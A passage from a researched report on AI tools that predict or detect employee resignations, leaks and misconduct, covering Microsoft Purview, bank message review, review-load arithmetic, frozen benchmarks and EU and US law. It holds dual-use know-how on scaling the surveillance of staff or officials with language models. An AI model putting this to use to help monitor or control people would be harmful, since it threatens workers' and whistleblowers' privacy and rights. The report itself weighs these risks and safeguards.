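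Someone who sends out ten résumés in a week is already looking for a job, so a tool that counts them detects a job search rather than predicting one. IBM's tool is meant to work much earlier. Rometty said that it prompts managers to "do something now so it never enters their mind". Detection is usually easier, but the warning may come only weeks before the resignation, and it can't identify a colleague who will become unhappy next year. The two kinds of tool can be hard to tell apart by their accuracy scores. Hess's algorithms were meant to predict resignations, but they may mostly have detected people who had already decided to leave. Any accuracy figure should therefore be reported with the time between the last data used and the departure.

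Detection can also go wrong, since recruiters visit job sites for work and other employees may visit them only to find out what a fair salary is. None of the reports gives precision or recall figures for Sangfor's system. The keywords seem to be especially weak evidence that someone will resign, because many people complain about low wages for years without leaving.

People who know about such tools try to avoid them. Chatham House reports that many Chinese office workers refuse to connect their own devices to the office Wi-Fi. Wang's *Chinese firms caught using spyware to track employee job-hunting* describes an editor in Beijing who updated her résumé at home on her own computer, had all her interviews online and never asked for time off. Her manager knew anyway, and told her so when she resigned. Chatham House describes recruitment software that collects profiles from job sites and notifies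 its users when someone updates a profile. If her manager had something similar, he could have learned of her search from the sites where she wanted other employers to find her, without access to her computer.

### How acting on a prediction spoils the test

If the man who posted on Maimai was telling the truth, nobody can now check whether he would have resigned, as the software predicted. In Hess's data, a dismissal counts as "no resignation", so if that company had dismissed everyone a perfect model flagged, all of the model's predictions of resignation would have appeared wrong.

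A raise can also make a correct warning look false, as it could at Whole Foods' high-risk stores. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 flagged people were going to leave. If their managers gave all 1,000 a raise and this persuaded half of the 200 to stay, only 100 would leave, and 10% of the warnings would look correct instead of 20%.

| | Nobody acts | Managers act on every flag |
|---|---|---|
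| Flagged people who leave | 200 | 100 |
| Other people who leave | 300 | 300 |
| Precision | 20% | 10% |
| Recall | 40% | 25% |
| Lift | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The tool is as good as before but appears much less accurate, and the more people the raises persuade to stay, the less accurate it appears. A new model trained on the later data might also learn that the people most at risk of resigning tend to stay, without learning that the raises are the reason.

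The employer can make the opposite mistake when it counts its savings. When 900 flagged people stay, it may conclude that it kept all of them, when the true number is 100. If replacing someone costs $50,000, it would then report savings of $45 million instead of $5 million, before subtracting the cost of the raises. A worse tool, with more false flags, would appear to save even more. IBM's $300 million figure depends on how many people would have left without the program. INFORMS gives the same amount as an estimate of Hewlett-Packard's potential savings, which depends on similar assumptions.

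Hewlett-Packard also credited its scores with helping to reduce turnover in a team of about 300 people, from 20% in some regions to 15%. Even if those rates applied to the whole team, that would mean 15 fewer people leaving a year. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in ten. If the company chose the team because its turnover was unusually high, some decline was likely even without the scores.

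A flag can also cause the resignation it predicts. A manager who learns that an employee is likely to leave may give the best projects to other people, and the employee may then leave as a result. At Hewlett-Packard, only a few senior managers received the scores, and most employees did not know the scores existed. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because those managers were supposed to act on the scores.

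Random assignment solves both problems. The employer randomly divides the 1,000 flagged people into two groups of 500, offers raises to one group, and doesn't tell managers who is in the other. If 100 people leave the group that wasn't offered raises, precision is 20%. If 50 leave the group that was, the raises cut departures by ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about four. To calculate recall, the employer also has to count departures among the 9,000 people it did not flag.

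With this design, the employer loses about 50 people it might have kept. The design is also acceptable only when the treatment is something harmless like a raise, because no employer should dismiss people at random to test its software. When an employer might punish the people it flags, it is better to calculate the scores, hide them from anyone who makes decisions about staff, and compare them with the personnel records six months later.

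Vendors may already have the data for such a check. *Predicting Employee Turnover*, a blog post by the monitoring software vendor Prodoscore, compares 707 employees with their colleagues at 90 companies. In June 2026, Prodoscore's model had rated the 707 as most likely to leave. All of them still had their jobs at the time, so the comparison shows how these employees behave at work but not whether the ratings were right. Their employers' records for the next six months would show whether they left, provided no manager had acted on the ratings.

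## Checking tools that flag leaks and misconduct, and counting their human reviewers

Employees who resign may take confidential files with them, so some employers check what they copy. Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for controlling data in Microsoft's office software, can start these checks automatically when someone resigns. It can also search messages for plans of sabotage, secret dealings and leaks, which makes it one of the closest commercial counterparts to loyalty surveillance.

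### What Purview looks for in messages

Purview sorts messages with classifiers, programs that recognise a type of content. According to Microsoft's *Learn about trainable classifiers*, each learns from hundreds of examples. In May 2022, Microsoft (2022) announced seven new classifiers for Communication Compliance, the part of Purview that checks what staff write. The table shows the four most relevant to loyalty surveillance and whether they were on Microsoft's list of ready-made classifiers in May 2026.

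| Classifier | What it was meant to detect (2022) | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers | Messages that explicitly express an intention to leave the organisation | Not on the list |
| Workplace collusion | Messages about secretive actions, such as concealing information or a private conversation | Not on the list under that name; "regulatory collusion" covers possible breaches of competition and securities law |
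| Corporate sabotage | Messages that explicitly mention deliberate damage to company property | On the list |
| Unauthorized disclosure | Sharing of content explicitly marked as confidential or internal | On the list |

Microsoft described the leavers classifier as an early signal that someone might take data. On 28 July 2022 it thanked customers for their feedback and said it would not release the classifier as planned. It gave no reason. The workplace collusion classifier was the closest to a tool for finding conspirators, but people also write secretively about job offers, illnesses and surprise parties. The classifier that appears to have replaced it has a narrower legal purpose.

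Microsoft counts recall and the false positive rate among its most important measures of a classifier, but its documentation gives neither figure for any of the four classifiers. Microsoft warns that the sabotage, collusion and disclosure classifiers can flag large numbers of newsletters and other mass mailings. In a Q&A session posted by Rusher (2025), a participant asked what a large company should do about "many many false positives". A Microsoft employee suggested reporting the errors and combining classifiers with other conditions.

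Purview uses language models for a separate group of classifiers, which look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's *Purview compliance portal* (2024) announced that these work in more than 100 languages, and Microsoft calls them "highly accurate" without giving a figure. Microsoft does not include the sabotage, collusion and disclosure classifiers in this group, and they work only in English. If those three still run on older technology, any published accuracy figure for them would probably understate what current AI could do with the same messages.

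Governments can buy these tools too. Handsontek's *Communication Compliance* reproduces an announcement of the sabotage, collusion and disclosure classifiers for Microsoft's US government customers. It does not show whether any agency has turned them on, or for what purpose.

### Combining a resignation with file activity

Insider Risk Management, another part of Purview, relies mainly on what people do with files. Microsoft describes a ready-made policy for detecting data theft by departing staff. When an employee gives notice, the personnel department records the resignation date and last working day. Purview imports these dates and starts scoring the employee's downloads, printing and copying to personal cloud storage. If the activity meets the policy's conditions, Purview creates an alert. An analyst then dismisses it or opens a case, and Microsoft says employers can pass serious cases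 to their lawyers.

An employer can also set someone's risk level from their resignation date alone, according to Handsontek's *Adaptive Protection*. Neither option needs a model that predicts resignations, because the employee has already resigned.

An invented example shows why the combination helps. Suppose 500 of 10,000 staff are serving out their notice, and ten of them and ten of the other 9,500 will take confidential files. A rule that flags unusually heavy copying catches 80% of the people who take files and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

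| Who the rule covers | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 16 | 499 | 3% | 80% |
| Only staff serving notice | 8 | about 25 | 25% | 40% |

Limiting the rule to people who have resigned makes each flag about eight times as likely to be correct, but it misses everyone who takes files and stays, such as an official who leaks for years. Microsoft says Purview doesn't evaluate people without a triggering event unless someone adds them by hand.

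Another ready-made policy covers "risky users", such as people with a poor performance review or a demotion. It can also cover anyone who sends five or more messages within 24 hours that a classifier labels as potentially threatening, harassing or discriminatory. The reasoning is that people under stress may leak or sabotage, although Microsoft acknowledges that most do not respond maliciously. Microsoft publishes no figures on how many people flagged this way later leak anything.

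### Blocking a transfer, detecting a leak and predicting a leaker

Vendors may describe all three of these as protection against leaks, but they are different tasks.

| Task | When the tool acts | What it has to recognise | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a transfer | As someone tries to send a file | A confidential file and a forbidden destination | Try to send harmless test files |
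| Detecting a leak | After information has left | A disclosure among many permitted transfers | Compare its flags with leaks found in other ways |
| Predicting a leaker | Before anyone tries | A person who will leak later | Record the scores and wait |

Blocking is the easiest to test because a company can send as many test files as it likes. Microsoft lets customers use its classifiers as conditions in rules that prevent unauthorised sharing. These rules work without information about motives, so they treat an employee who types the wrong address in the same way as a spy. They also cannot stop an official from telling a journalist what a document says.

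If Purview stops a transfer, the company may never learn whether the sender meant any harm, and a tool that predicts disloyalty would need that evidence. A high success rate at blocking transfers is therefore not evidence that a tool can identify disloyal people.

Insider Risk Management mostly detects suspicious activity, though employers can use its risk levels as predictions. Microsoft says detection takes one hour for the text of an email and 24 hours for an attachment, which is soon enough to begin an investigation but too late to prevent the leak.

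### Why leak predictions are hard to score

Suppose a company with 10,000 staff discovers five leakers in a year, and its tool had flagged four of them. Measured recall is 80%, but with only five cases the true figure could plausibly be between about 28% and more than 99%. An employer testing a model that predicts resignations might have hundreds of cases.

Undetected leaks can also bias the result. Suppose another 15 leakers were never discovered, and the tool had flagged only three of them because they were more careful. True recall would be 7 out of 20, or 35%, less than half the measured figure. More years of data would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

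A useless tool can look perfect if investigators examine only the people it flags, because every leaker they find will be someone it flagged and recall will appear to be 100%. A tool that picked 100 of the 10,000 staff at random would get the same score if just one of them turned out to be a leaker. Earlier suspicion can add to the problem. According to Microsoft, an AI agent that ranks Purview's insider-risk alerts may take into account how many open cases a person already has, so people already under investigation may be investigated even more.

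A fair test needs leaks that were discovered without the tool, for instance when a newspaper published a document. Investigators could also examine a random sample of people whom the tool had not flagged. With 20 leakers among 10,000 staff, they would have to investigate about 500 people to find one. Few employers would pay for that, and it would intrude on hundreds of innocent people.

Microsoft publishes no recall figure for predicting or detecting leakers with Purview. Purview therefore shows that companies can buy the components of a loyalty surveillance system, but not how well those components work.

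### How banks review messages

Banks provide better evidence about the human work involved, because many have a legal duty to supervise what their staff write. Microsoft cites one US example, Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. *Control 1.10 — Portal Walkthrough*, by judeper, lists further US rules on creating and keeping records.

The work usually goes through five steps:

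1. The bank captures emails, chats and other messages in an archive, and turns phone calls into text.
2. Software flags some of the messages, using a list of keywords or a model.
3. A reviewer reads each flagged message and decides whether it needs further attention. In Purview, the reviewer can tag it as compliant, non-compliant or questionable.
4. A reviewer who suspects a violation escalates the message to a more senior colleague, an investigator or a lawyer.
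5. The bank keeps a record of the messages and decisions, so that it can show a regulator what it did.

Keyword lists cause many of the problems in the second step. Saifr's *Survey* gives the example of an alert set off by the phrase "stealing bases" in a conversation about baseball. Saifr sells AI for compliance work, so it gains if banks think their old tools are inadequate.

The survey it describes is nevertheless a rare source of figures on flag volumes. Saifr commissioned A-Team Group, a financial technology publisher and research firm, to interview compliance and technology executives at 16 firms, including investment banks and hedge funds. According to A-Team Insight's *New White Paper*, the largest firms scan between 10 and 20 million messages a day, partly because each press of the enter key in a chat counts as a message. One large institution scanned 5.5 million messages a day and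 flagged about 0.1%. Saifr puts this at 7,000 flags, which is closer to 0.13%.

The interviewees said that more than 90% of their flags were false, and some put the figure as high as 99%, so precision was between about 1% and 10%. The industry calls the share of flags that are wrong the "false positive rate", but the term usually means the share of harmless messages that are flagged. By that definition, the rate was far lower, at most about 0.13% at the institution that flagged 0.13% of its messages.

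These estimates come from executives at only 16 firms, chosen for a vendor's survey, and may not represent the industry. But such low precision is plausible when misconduct is rare. FinTech Global's *AI supervision* (2026), which draws on the surveillance vendor Theta Lake, says that misconduct often makes up less than 0.01% of messages. At that base rate, even a tool with a precision of 5% would have a lift of more than 500.

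### Counting the hours of human review

Review load is the hours of human work needed to check a tool's flags, per 1,000 people monitored. Suppose a bank has 10,000 staff who send 500,000 messages a day, and its software flags 0.1% of them, or 500 messages. At five minutes each, reviewers need about 42 hours a day, so the daily review load is 4.2 hours per 1,000 staff. If each reviewer can read flags for seven hours a day, the bank needs six reviewers.

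If a language model reads the flags first and closes 80% of them, people have 100 left to review, which takes about eight hours. The bank also has to find out whether the model closes real cases. It could have people check a random tenth of the 400 closed flags, which would take about three more hours. The table compares these options with a model that only removes 40% of the false flags, assuming that 475 of the original 500 were false.

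| First review | Flags that people check per day | Hours per day | Daily review load per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 500 | 42 | 4.2 |
| A model removes 40% of false flags | 310 | 26 | 2.6 |
| A model closes 80% of all flags | 100 | 8 | 0.8 |
| The same, and people check a tenth of the closed flags | 140 | 12 | 1.2 |

Suppose the model wrongly closes 5 of the 25 real cases each day. A daily sample of 40 closed flags would contain none of the five more than half the time, so one day without a miss is little evidence that the model is catching every case. Over 20 working days, the bank would expect to find ten wrongly closed cases, and would estimate that the model had closed about 100 real cases and kept 400, for a recall of 80%. Because that estimate is based on only ten cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 89%.

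Sampling closed flags cannot reveal misconduct that the software never flagged. If 0.01% of the bank's messages are misconduct, there are 50 real cases a day, and the 500 flags contain only half of them. The other 25 are among the 499,500 messages the software did not flag. Reviewers would have to read about 20,000 of these to find one missed case, which would take more than 330 hours even at a minute each. Recall for the whole process would be 40%, because the software finds half of the cases and the model keeps 80% of those.

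Review load also excludes the time spent investigating correct flags. If each of the 25 real cases took two hours to investigate, that would add 50 hours a day, more than the first review took before the bank used a model. A-Team Insight reports that reviewers and managers spend 40% to 60% of their time on false alerts. Since more than 90% of flags are false, either each real case must take much longer than a false one, or staff must spend a large part of the day on other work. A model that closes false flags would not reduce the time spent on real cases or other work.

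### Language models as first reviewers

Banks have begun to use language models to reduce alerts. One unnamed firm in the A-Team survey cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000 by tuning a language model. If each alert takes five minutes to review, that would reduce the work from about 75,000 hours to about 1,300. Neither A-Team Insight nor Saifr gives the period over which the firm counted its alerts.

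They also do not report how many real cases the model discarded. If 99% of the original alerts were false, there were 9,000 real ones, and all of them could be among the remaining 16,000. If 90% were false, there were 90,000 real ones, and the model must have discarded at least 74,000 of them. Both percentages are within the range the interviewees gave, so the model may have kept every real case or discarded most of them.

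The firm may also be unusual. Saifr says that firms using language models can cut false positives by 30% to 40% or more, and at that rate most of the human work would remain. Some interviewees doubted that vendors' AI was very useful in practice, and one said that "the jury's still out". Others were looking into having AI close groups of similar alerts in bulk. This would save much more time than closing them one by one, but a single misjudgement could dismiss every alert in the group.

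Microsoft offers an AI triage agent that does the first review of insider-risk alerts, sorting them into "needs attention", "less urgent" and "not categorized" and explaining its choices. Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management* (2025) announced the agent's general release. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* says the agent replaces the manual work of opening each alert, reviewing the person's activity and judging how serious it is. In 2026 Microsoft added more detailed summaries of users' behaviour.

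People still have a lot to review. Microsoft tells customers to analyse by hand any alerts that the agent doesn't evaluate. The agent's preview version did not analyse alerts that contained only email or device activity. For message review, Microsoft says that Purview takes no action until a human investigator has looked at the message. A customer could formally meet this requirement by approving flags after barely looking at them.

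An agent that ranks alerts can improve recall without reducing the number of reviewers. According to Microsoft's *Automate the triage of potential data and user risks to prioritize alerts*, organisations face an average of 66 data security alerts a day, up from 52 in 2023, and review only 63% of them. If they chose which alerts to read at random, they would miss about 37% of the real cases. A perfect ranking would let the same staff read all the real cases, provided these made up less than 63% of the alerts.

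Adoption is likely to grow. Microsoft's 2026 survey found that 82% of organisations planned to use generative AI in data security, up from 64% a year earlier, but Microsoft sells these tools and the figures cover plans, not actual use. NICE Actimize, which sells surveillance software to banks, also argues for language models in *From Alert Fatigue to Intelligent Oversight* (2026), on the grounds that alerts keep increasing while the number of analysts does not. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that some firms are handing part of the first review to AI, but not how many violations they now miss.

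Human reviewers miss violations too. RegTech Analyst's *The truth about AI false positive reduction* describes how people who face hundreds of false alerts begin to dismiss them faster and less critically. A fair test would give the same flags to a model and to ordinary reviewers, with neither seeing the other's decisions, and have experienced investigators check a sample of decisions from both. If tired reviewers missed 30% of real cases, a model that missed 20% would be an improvement.

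### What review load indicates about replacing human watchers

Review load is the most direct measure of how far AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on trusted people. A tool might have a high AUC and still produce more flags than a small group could read. In the bank example, 10,000 staff need six reviewers, or fewer than two with a model and some sampling. At the same rates, a civil service of a million people would need about 600 reviewers, or about 170 with the model and sampling. Secret police forces of the past also needed people to collect the information, which banks have already automated.

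A tool can achieve a low review load by flagging almost nothing, so review load is a useful indicator only when reported with recall. Suppose the bank's software flagged 1% of messages instead of 0.1% to try to catch subtler cases. Reading the flags would take people about 417 hours a day, which might rule out such a broad search. If a model could reliably close 98% of the flags, only about eight hours would remain. The system might then catch many more people with the same number of reviewers, and a survey that only counted reviewers would not show this improvement.

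Banks may also have more reason than a ruler to check flags, because a bank that wrongly accuses a trader may lose an employee or a lawsuit. A ruler who cared little about innocent officials could act on flags without review, and would then need no reviewers however inaccurate the tool was. The workplace figures show how much labour careful monitoring requires, which may be more than a government would choose to use.

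### When staff leave the monitored channels

These figures cover only the messages an employer captures. Interviewees in the A-Team survey said Signal, Telegram and personal WhatsApp accounts were still hard to monitor reliably, and that firms responded by banning channels they couldn't record. An article from GARP, an association of risk professionals, says that more than 40% of financial firms still ban channels such as WhatsApp, and calls this "a false sense of security".

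US penalties are good evidence that many bankers ignored such rules. In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million to two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, for failing to preserve business messages. In September 2022 the same regulators announced more than $1.8 billion in penalties against other large financial firms. By the end of September 2024, the SEC alone had imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms for such failures. Another twelve firms agreed to pay it about $63 million in January 2025.

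The penalties were for failures to keep records, so they don't show that the messages concealed fraud. Many people may have used the apps because they were convenient. But these employees worked in one of the most closely monitored industries, and the SEC found that supervisors and senior executives had broken the rules too. The totals don't show what share of messages firms failed to keep, since fines also depend on factors such as a firm's size and how much it cooperated.

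Violations on channels a monitoring tool can't read could greatly reduce its recall. If a model catches 80% of violations in the messages it reads, but half of all violations take place on other channels, its overall recall is 40%. Even a perfect model could not exceed 50%. The most careful people would probably use the unread channels, so tests on archived messages would overstate how well the tool worked against those with the most to hide. Any published recall figure should therefore come with an estimate of how much relevant communication the tool never captured.

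## Repeating the tests as AI improves without harming employees

The accuracy figures that vendors and employers have published for workplace tools over many years may not show a trend in AI capability, because they can change for many reasons unrelated to AI. Aware's sentiment model scored 87.3% in one comparison and 85.8% in another, and the difference could come entirely from the test messages. Microsoft announced a classifier for "workplace collusion" and later listed one for "regulatory collusion", so recall figures for the two would describe different behaviour. A bank may receive fewer alerts because its model is better or only because its threshold for alerts is stricter.

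A change of customers can have the same effect, because precision depends on the base rate. If a vendor whose leak detector has a precision of 14% starts selling it to companies where leakers are twice as common, precision rises to about 25% with no change to the software.

### How a frozen test works

A frozen test is a fixed set of data and scoring rules on which researchers run successive AI models, so that changes in score reflect the models. It has five steps:

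1. Choose one target behaviour and define it narrowly enough that two people would nearly always agree on whether a case counts. For leaking, this might be sending a document marked confidential outside the organisation without permission.
2. Fix the data and the labels that say which cases are real.
3. Fix the number of flags each model may use, based on how many a team of reviewers could check.
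4. Run each new model, and rerun at least one old one.
5. Report recall, precision, review load and cost, with a margin of error for each.

The third step matters because a model can catch more people just by flagging more. Rerunning an old model shows whether the test has accidentally changed. Companies withdraw their models, so the old model should be one researchers can download and keep.

Keeping everything but the model fixed is difficult. A new model may do badly with instructions written for an older one, so researchers could test it once with the old instructions and once with instructions they have revised, using separate practice data and a fixed number of hours. A model may also refuse to judge whether someone is a leaker, and researchers should count these refusals separately because another version of the same model might not refuse. If they find a wrong label, they have to correct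 it and rescore every earlier model.

### An invented example of two models with the same review budget

Suppose a research institute holds old records on 10,000 employees from several companies, 100 of whom leaked documents. Each model may flag 200 people. Reviewers need 15 minutes per flag and cost $40 an hour. These figures and the results in the table are invented.

| | Older model, 200 flags | Newer model, 200 flags | Newer model, 90 flags |
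|---|---|---|---|
| Leakers caught | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Recall | 40% (±10 points) | 60% (±10 points) | 40% (±10 points) |
| Precision | 20% (±6 points) | 30% (±6 points) | 44% (±10 points) |
| Review load per 1,000 people | 5 hours | 5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Cost of running the model | $200 | $600 | $600 |
| Total cost with reviewers | $2,200 | $2,600 | $1,500 |

With the same review budget, the newer model catches 20 more leakers. The margins of error for the two recall figures just touch, but both models judged the same people, so researchers can compare them case by case. If the newer model caught 25 leakers the older one missed, and missed 5 the older one caught, the gain is 20 percentage points, plus or minus about 10. The review load is also uncertain, at 3.3 to 6.7 hours if each flag took 10 to 20 minutes.

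As the last column shows, the newer model can match the older one's recall with only 90 flags, which cuts the reviewers' work by more than half. A ruler with few trusted people might value this more than catching extra leakers.

The precision figures would be lower in an ordinary company, because the institute has gathered an unusually large number of leakers to make the test informative. If only 10 in 10,000 people leaked and the newer model's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would be about 4%.

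A frozen test also doesn't measure how people adapt. The employees in the records wrote without knowing what later models could do, so a rising score shows that AI has become better at reading old behaviour. Researchers would need to add recent data every few years and test both old and new models on it. If the old models did worse on the new data, people might have learned to hide better, although other changes in how they write could have the same effect.

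### Where the test data could come from

The table compares five possible sources.

| Source | What speaks for it | Main weakness | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released corporate email, such as Enron's | Real messages that anyone can use to check a result | Models have probably seen it in training | The writers never gave it |
| Synthetic messages | Certain labels, and a fresh set whenever researchers need one | They reflect their author's idea of how a leaker writes | Not needed if they contain no real person's data |
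| Volunteers playing roles | Researchers know the truth about everyone, and people really try to hide | Low stakes and artificial behaviour | Genuine if volunteers don't depend on the organiser |
| Old company records held by a trusted party | Real conduct and real consequences | Some cases never came to light | Usually missing or doubtful |
| Audits of deployed tools | They cover what employers actually use | Settings change, and managers may already have acted on the flags | Employees had little choice about the monitoring |

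Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. A federal regulator published Enron employees' email during an investigation. A widely used version contains roughly half a million messages from about 150 people, many of them senior managers. Language models have very probably trained on these messages and on news reports about who went to prison. A model might therefore flag an executive because it has learned of his conviction, even if nothing in his email is suspicious.

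This problem, called contamination, could create a false trend if newer models have absorbed more of this material. Replacing the names helps only partly, since a model may still recognise the text. Researchers can compare a model's score on the Enron messages with its score on similar unpublished messages. A much higher score on the Enron messages would suggest that the model had memorised some of them.

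Synthetic messages avoid this if researchers write new ones for each test and keep them private. But the test is then no longer frozen, so researchers also have to run old models on the new version to compare results. Synthetic messages are most useful for checking a specific weakness, such as misreading sarcasm, but they can be too easy for AI, as Haman's posts probably were.

Role play provides data on people who are trying not to be caught. Researchers could have 200 volunteers run a fictional company for two weeks, secretly ask 20 of them to pass a document to an outsider, and pay a bonus to those who escape detection. But volunteers may be careless because they risk losing only a bonus rather than a career, which would make a model look better at detecting leakers than it is. Innocent players may also behave oddly because they suspect one another, which would make the model look worse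 than it is.

Old company records come closest to the real task. A university or statistics office could remove the names, run each model on its own computers and release only the totals. This is difficult with models that run only on the vendor's servers, because the messages would have to leave the institution. The records may also miss some leakers, so when a new model flags someone listed as innocent, the test will count a false positive even if the model is right.

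Consent is a problem whenever the data comes from an employer. An employee who needs the job may not feel free to refuse, and may worry that refusing looks suspicious. Even if the employee agrees, the people who wrote to them have not. The trusted party could ask former employees instead, without telling the company who agreed. This makes refusal safer but biases the sample, since people who once leaked documents are probably the least likely to take part.

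Where the law permits it, old records are probably the best basis for a long series of tests, and role play can serve as a separate test of concealment. If scores on both rose by similar amounts, neither artificial behaviour nor undiscovered leaks could easily explain the rise.

### Whether researchers should run such tests

The case for repeating the tests is strongest for records that already exist, because running a new model on them adds little surveillance and the results can expose false claims. An independent test could also give employees evidence to challenge flawed monitoring tools, which GAO warns can lead to poor evaluations, lower pay, discipline or dismissal. The public has an interest in learning early if AI is becoming good enough to help a ruler control officials, and without open tests, vendors and governments may be the only ones who know.

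Critics can reply that running a test makes the task seem legitimate. If a respected university publishes a yearly ranking of leak detectors, they may come to seem like ordinary office software, and a vendor could advertise a good score while ignoring the warnings published with it. The test could also harm the people whose data it uses. Some leakers are whistleblowers, and a better model may identify one whom the employer never found.

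Publishing results also carries a dual-use risk, since the same information can protect or harm people. From a report that a model misses sarcastic complaints, employees can learn that the tool is unreliable, but the vendor can also learn what to fix. A ranking might help a small government choose which model to buy.

The risk of publishing depends largely on how much it would tell these buyers that they couldn't learn alone. A large state with its own archives can run the same test in secret, so a published average would probably help it little. A detailed list of errors and the instructions that corrected them could save a vendor months of work. This favours publishing how well AI performs but withholding how to improve it. The benefit of publishing is also uncertain, because it depends on legislators, courts or officials using the warning to strengthen protections.

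Several safeguards would reduce the risks:

- **No personnel action.** The employer never receives individual scores, and the researchers commit in advance not to identify or investigate anyone a model flags.
- **Independent review.** A board that includes employee representatives approves the test and can stop it. Neither the vendor nor the employer controls publication.
- **Group-level reporting.** Published results cover groups too large to reveal any individual.
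- **Withheld test items.** The test messages stay private, which protects the people who wrote them and keeps the messages out of training data.
- **Scores without tuning advice.** Researchers publish recall, precision, review load and cost, but not the instructions they gave the models or examples of their mistakes.

Under these rules, other researchers can't fully check a result because they can't see the messages or instructions. A second team could repeat the test inside the same institution, which would catch many errors, but the public would still have to trust both teams. Researchers could also report only the best score each year without naming the model. This would still show the trend and give buyers less help choosing a model, but it would not expose a particular vendor's false claim.

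### What European law allows

Researchers can study only the data and tools that the law lets them use. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including inferring people's emotions at work. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limits this ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices and the way someone types. The ban covers inferring an employee's anger from their typing patterns, but not from the words they type. An employer could therefore break the ban by inferring emotions from the voices on a video call, but comply with it by inferring them from a transcript.

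The exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission interprets both narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer could not justify scanning faces to prevent theft or fraud. General monitoring for stress or burnout does not qualify either. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train its staff if the results are not shared with personnel managers and do not affect assessment or promotion. Research with volunteers could restrict its results in a similar way, though this alone would not make the research lawful.

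Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, which matter more than emotions for predicting defection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes this as doubtful, and gives the example of software that uses facial expressions in meetings to detect an employee's plan to resign. The Commission's non-binding guidelines include intentions in the ban. The AI Act also bans AI that uses biometric data to infer an individual's political opinions or union membership, with an exception for law enforcement. A device like the one in Hefei, which supposedly judged party members' loyalty from facial scans, might fall under this ban as well.

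Data protection law covers more because it also applies to text. It restricts the reuse of data for new purposes, so a company can't hand over old email just because a researcher asks. It also limited emotion analysis before the AI Act did. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank in 2022 to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The authority said employees' interests had to be weighed separately because of their subordinate position.

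The law firm Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that EU data protection law also generally prevents employers from making decisions with significant legal effects on staff by automated means alone. The AI Act will add duties for AI used in recruitment, personnel management and performance evaluation, including human oversight and giving information to workers' representatives, but the EU has postponed these from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Researchers who hoped to use that information will have to wait until then.

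### What American law requires employers to disclose

The United States has no comparable federal rule. Biometric Update's *Digital surveillance tools are reshaping workplace privacy, GAO warns* describes federal privacy protections as narrow and reports that the Trump administration rescinded or paused earlier efforts to issue guidance. The federal agencies that investigate discrimination, labour-rights and safety cases do not track how often complaints involve digital monitoring, so complaint records can't make up for the lack of rules and guidance.

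The Stop Spying Bosses Act, introduced in the Senate on 18 June 2026, would require employers to disclose what data they collect, how they use it and who can see it. According to EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill, it would also prohibit using worker data to monitor union activity or political views. LegiScan's *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

Several states have gone further. Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* compares four of them, and Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) explains the Connecticut rules that took effect on 1 October.

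| State | What employers must tell staff | Does it cover public employers? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | The types of monitoring and, with some exceptions, where on the premises it may occur | Yes |
| Delaware | That they monitor phone, email or internet use, either daily or once with the employee's acknowledgement | Yes |
| Maine | That they monitor, before they begin and then every year; applicants must learn of it too | Yes |
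| New York | That they monitor communications, in writing when someone is hired | No |

These notices could help researchers find employers that monitor staff, but employers need not disclose in them whether a tool uses AI or how accurate it is. The notices may also omit the monitoring most relevant to leaks, because Connecticut lets employers monitor some suspected wrongdoing without prior notice. Business groups opposed Maine's law partly because notice could alert people under scrutiny, according to Brightmine's *Maine Passes Employer Surveillance Law*. If those groups are right, data from before and after such a law may not be comparable, because some people will have changed how they write.

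From 1 January 2027, employers in California may not use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) doesn't limit the ban to biometric data, so it appears to cover sentiment analysis of a named employee's messages, which the EU's ban doesn't cover. The California ban applies to state and local government as well as companies. It has exceptions, including one for some defence and national security work where federal rules or contracts make a tool reasonably necessary. The penalty is at most $500 per violation.

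An earlier version of AB 1883 would also have stopped employers from inferring whether workers were engaged in legally protected activity, which can include union organising, but the final law omits this ban. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) still summarises the broader bill above the full text of the narrower law, so anyone recording legal changes for a yearly series should read the full text.

*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* reports that a second California law, SB 947, forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss someone, and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Dent (2026), in *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, reports that the state has enacted new laws on AI in dismissals and monitoring. However, state rules may not last. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends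 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has been contesting federal moves to override them since December 2025.

### How bans can separate adoption from capability

A ban can reduce the use of a tool without making the AI behind it worse. Suppose 10% of firms analyse employees' voices for anger, and a ban cuts this to 2% over three years. Over the same period, the best model goes from detecting 40% of the angry recordings in a fixed set made by volunteers to detecting 60%. A survey of employers would show a steep decline in use, but a government that ignored or repealed the ban would have a better tool than before.

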